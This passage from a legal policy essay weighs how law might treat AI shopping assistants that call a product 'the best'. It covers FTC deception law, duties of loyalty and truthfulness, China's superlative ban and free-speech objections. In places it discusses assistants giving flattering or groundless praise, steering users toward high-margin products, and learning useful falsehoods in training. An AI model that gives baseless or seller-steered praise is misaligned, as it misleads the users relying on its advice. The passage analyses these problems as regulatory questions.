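To apply that method to the blender, suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of users hear "the best budget blender" as a loose recommendation, and the other 30 percent think the assistant compared several blenders. The first meaning scores 0.9 out of 1 because the blender is decent. The second scores 0 because the assistant made no such comparison.

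0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63

If the pass mark were 0.5, the sentence would pass, but it could still be deceptive under existing law because a significant minority took a false message from it. A standard meant to be stricter than the law that applies to people can therefore be more lenient when most listeners understand a sentence in a harmless way.

A legal presumption would avoid that problem and cover the baseless recommendation directly. But it could also cover the disputed recommendation if that recommendation came from the model's training and the company could not show how. If the presumption applied to all praise, it would treat even "Great choice!" as a factual endorsement. That is hard to justify when the investors Osovsky studied ignored most vague praise and Thomas found that it had only a tiny effect on Airbnb bookings.

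### A duty of loyalty or honesty

The law professor James Grimmelmann worked out a duty of loyalty for search engines in "Speech Engines", a 2014 article in the *Minnesota Law Review*. He thought Google resembled an adviser, because users come to it with a purpose and want help. Some lawyers instead saw it as a conduit for other people's websites, and others saw it as an editor with opinions of its own.

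In The Laboratorium's *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), a blog post about the article, Grimmelmann argues that disagreement over the right search results does not justify regulation, but that the law may prevent dishonesty. In his view, a search engine may rank websites in a way that others find foolish, but it may not deliberately give users worse results than it could while presenting them as its best.

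This distinction suits product recommendations, which also have no single correct ranking. A loyal assistant could hold unusual opinions about blenders, but a shop could not instruct it to recommend the highest-margin model as the best one for the user. The FTC's 2026 proposal would reach much the same result through deception law.

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first. If trust is enough to create that duty, it might also apply to review sites. Tushnet (2013), in notes on an early discussion of the theory, records this doubt as the question "Is Yelp also a fiduciary?" A legislature could limit the duty to assistants that ask about a user's needs and then recommend a product, but it would still have to explain why a review site that people trust just as much owes them less.

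The larger difficulty is that a duty of loyalty does not cover baseless praise. If an assistant favours no seller and has not compared the options, it has no better recommendation to hide.

A test of honesty would also miss some false praise, because an assistant that sincerely rated every blender highly would pass it. Evans and colleagues distinguish an honest system, which states only what it believes, from a truthful one, whose statements are true. They would not rely on honesty alone, since nobody can reliably check what a model believes. They also warn that if training rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood.

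A duty to take care over the truth would go further. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry more about "careless speech" than about obvious inventions. They use the term for confident, plausible answers that contain small errors, oversimplifications or bias. They note that companies encourage people to trust these answers and then disclaim them. Microsoft, for example, compared using Bing to having a research assistant, but told users to double-check the facts before making decisions.

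Wachter and her colleagues searched European law for duties to tell the truth and found only a few, mostly limited to particular professions, sectors or state institutions. They therefore propose a new duty for companies that provide general-purpose models or commercial products based on them. These companies would have to reduce careless speech and draw on a wider, more representative range of sources, under standards that the public helped to set. In a news release about the work, Wachter argues that the present incentives are to limit liability and maximise profit, not to make models more truthful (University of Oxford, 2024).

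They found the most promising precedent in a German ruling that made Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court reasoned similarly in its ruling on AI Overviews, but neither ruling created a general duty to tell the truth.

Praise without any grounds is a fair example of careless speech. But Wachter and colleagues are mainly concerned with science, education and shared knowledge, and a company can't work out which blender is best from a duty to tell the truth. For recommendations, the duty would have to concern the grounds for the praise, so the assistant would have to look at some alternatives before ranking a product or tell the user that it had not. Ayres and Balkin would require the highest standard of care when an AI program does a fiduciary's work, which might include managing someone's savings but hardly choosing a kitchen appliance.

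### China's ban on superlatives

Article 9 of the *Advertising Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) prohibits words such as "national-level", "the most" and "the best" in advertisements. When the revised law took effect that September, *Time* reported fines from around $30,000 to nearly $160,000.

Such a rule is attractive because a regulator can enforce it without a survey, but in practice it has needed much explanation. According to China Briefing's *Chinese Advertising Law*, the wording was so vague that it seemed to cover superlatives in any context, and officials punished companies excessively. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued an enforcement guide in 2023 to correct this. Covington's *SAMR Issues Guideline on Absolute Terms in Advertisements* (2023) explains that the guide interprets the ban according to its purpose, which is to give consumers accurate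 information.

SAMR's *广告绝对化用语执法指南* (2023) allows a company to use superlatives that express only its attitude to service or its aspirations, such as a promise to strive for the best. SAMR's earlier draft, *广告绝对化用语执法指南（征求意见稿）* (2022), also exempted truthful comparisons among a company's own products.

Companies got around the ban by inventing narrow categories in which they could come first. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026) explains how a further guide, issued in June 2026, limits this. An advertiser that cites data to call its product the best or number one now loses an exemption if the claim covers an area smaller than a province or an industry narrower than the official classifications. It also loses the exemption if no national or industry standard exists for that specific product. A claim to be "the best budget blender" would probably lose the exemption, even with good data.

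An advertising phrase can break the rules even when the product is good. The Henan Provincial Government's *开封市市场监管局办理的某公司发布绝对化用语广告案* (2025) describes a company in Kaifeng whose website called its irrigation controller the best choice for farmland projects. After officials intervened, the company deleted the phrase and submitted eight inspection reports, all with passing results. The officials still considered the phrase a violation, but they treated it as minor, partly because of those reports, and cited rules that allow them to waive a penalty for a first offence. The company could presumably have written "an excellent choice" instead and told its customers much the same thing without a violation.

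The ban would also not cover many assistants, because the law applies only to commercial advertising. It probably covers a shop's assistant but not an unpaid general assistant. SAMR's *互联网广告可识别性执法指南* (2024), its guidance on identifying online advertisements, states that a message can be an advertisement whether or not it is labelled. It also mentions platforms that alter the natural ranking of results or attach shopping links. An assistant that did either might be advertising, but one that only gave a groundless opinion would not be.

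Article 38 of the same law is more relevant here because it requires the speaker to have a basis for the praise, whereas Article 9 only bans some words. It forbids endorsers to recommend products they have not used. The article would be awkward to apply to software, since assistants do not use household products such as blenders and the law defines endorsers as people and organisations.

### The free-speech case

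American critics of the FTC's proposal argue that rules about what AI systems tell people violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that developers exercise editorial judgement when they choose training data and set policies for a model's answers. It compares those answers to search results, which a federal court called "opinions" in a 2003 case against Google. It adds that users have a right to receive the model's answers.

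ICLE relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about state laws on social media. The Court reasoned that a government interferes with protected speech when it tries to change the mix of views a platform presents. Techdirt applies this to AI, arguing that the FTC's term "steering" describes what the Court calls editing. It also notes that in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency would have had to evaluate the news coverage.

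Other groups make the same point about the government's role. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. The R Street Institute warns in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that Section 5 does not give the FTC unlimited authority to police algorithmic speech.

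Sayyed is more cautious about *Moody*, which did not decide how the First Amendment applies to AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open whether a choice that a platform leaves to a language model was made by a human with free-speech rights.

Sayyed also discusses *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2026. Under the decision, rules that target a viewpoint are presumptively unconstitutional even when they apply to a licensed professional talking to one client. A legislature therefore cannot dictate an assistant's opinions just by classifying it as an adviser. But the Court also kept fraud among the traditional categories where content rules do not automatically face the strictest constitutional test.

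ICLE accepts that the FTC may act against false factual claims in marketing, and that commercial speech receives less protection. The objection is therefore weak against a rule requiring a company to disclose its commission, because the commission is a plain fact. It is also fairly weak against rules for a shop's assistant, which speaks for a seller. It is strongest against rules for an unpaid general assistant, whose recommendation looks more like a magazine review.

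The objection also affects the four options differently. ICLE stresses that the government must carry the full burden of proof in a fraud case, so a presumption requiring companies to disprove deception would be vulnerable. A ban on calling a product "the best" even when it is the best would be even more vulnerable.

Ayres and Balkin reply that courts often require proof of a guilty state of mind in speech cases because people might otherwise be too frightened to speak, but a program cannot be frightened. Listeners have rights too, but a falsehood does not gain extra protection because someone wanted to hear it. Their argument is persuasive about the software but less so about its developer, because a company that feared liability could tell its assistant to stop recommending products entirely.

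### Would plain advice disappear?

ICLE warns that overly broad enforcement would encourage developers to tell consumers less. Lawyers would prefer that an assistant say "Several factors may be relevant to your decision" rather than "Buy this one." Users already get plenty of disclaimers. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Google warns that Gemini may sometimes be inaccurate.

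Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a truthfulness standard could lead to caveats on every statement. They expect the market to limit this, because constant caveats would irritate users and developers would compete to avoid them. That seems plausible, but a company might still irritate its customers to avoid a lawsuit.

A better protection is to write the rule so that hedging gives no legal advantage. The law could require an assistant that praises a product either to have some grounds or to admit plainly that it has none. An assistant with grounds could still write, "Buy this one. It came first in both tests I found." An assistant without them could write, "I haven't compared it with others," which takes only six words and tells the user exactly what to doubt.

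Courts would also have to watch for praise that begins with "I think". Evans and colleagues point out that it is very hard to check a system's statements about its own thoughts. If users hear "I think this is the best blender" as information about the blender, the company should not be able to defend it as a report on the model's state of mind.

### Competition and easy comparison

Sayyed argues that the FTC should consider how easily people can compare assistants side by side or look up public benchmarks. ICLE adds that users can switch if an assistant disappoints them. It gives the example of Google, which quickly revised its image generator in 2024 after the public criticised the inaccurate pictures.

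Those pictures were visibly wrong, but a shopper who buys a mediocre blender on an assistant's advice sees a blender that works and has no reason to switch assistants. Asking a second assistant helps only if it doesn't have the same faults. Competition may even make flattery worse, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic model.

Competition would work better if shoppers could see how often each assistant praises poor products. Evans and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could test AI systems already in use and publish the falsehoods they find, much as consumer groups test appliances.

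They also suggest that users ask the assistant follow-up questions. Someone told that a blender is the best can ask, "Did you compare it with any others?" A false "yes" would be a factual claim, which existing law already covers, but this protects only people who think to ask.

### Is it unfair to single out assistants?

Applying the present rule by role would treat an assistant like a person doing the same job. A company might ask why its assistant should be more careful than an influencer who gushes about a blender or a salesman who calls it the finest ever made, but that comparison understates what the law already requires of people. A paid influencer must disclose the payment, and a salesman who claims to have tested ten blenders is liable if he tested none.

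Any stricter rule has to rest on a relevant difference between people and software. The differences Evans and colleagues identify are mostly about cost and control. A company can test its assistant on 200 products and log every search, which nobody could reasonably demand of a salesman. That is a good reason to require testing and records, but a much weaker reason to decide that the same words mean more when an assistant uses them, which nobody has yet shown.

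### Testing the options on two blenders

The table applies each option to the two recommendations. It splits the duty to the user into loyalty and care because they give different results.

| Rule | "The best budget blender", after no comparison | The same words, based on a dozen reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule, applied by role | Caught if a survey and the logs prove a false implied claim | Safe |
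| Presumption covering all praise | Caught, along with "Great choice!" | Safe only if the company can show its grounds |
| Duty of loyalty | Missed, because there is no hidden aim | Safe |
| Duty of care over the truth | Caught if the duty covers the grounds for an opinion | Safe if the assistant need not agree with most testers |
| Ban on superlatives in advertising | Missed if the assistant is not advertising | Missed there too, but punished if a shop's assistant says it |

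The present rule comes closest to passing, and its main weakness is the cost of proof. A narrow presumption could reduce that cost. When a user asks an assistant with no apparent stake which product to buy, and it ranks one above the rest, the law could presume that the answer implies the assistant considered some alternatives. The company could rebut this with a survey showing that users did not understand the answer that way, or the assistant could avoid the presumption by telling the user that it had not compared the products.

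The regulator would still have to prove that the implied claim was false, which should make the presumption easier to defend under the First Amendment. The disputed recommendation would be safe because the assistant had read the reviews. A shop's "Great choice!" would still count as an ordinary boast.

Even this modest change assumes that users who ask for the best blender generally expect some comparison. That is likely, but a regulator should test it before adopting the presumption. A survey of a few thousand people, using several assistants and a proper control, would cost far less than proving that expectation separately in every case. If the survey found that few users expected a comparison, the regulator should keep the present rule.
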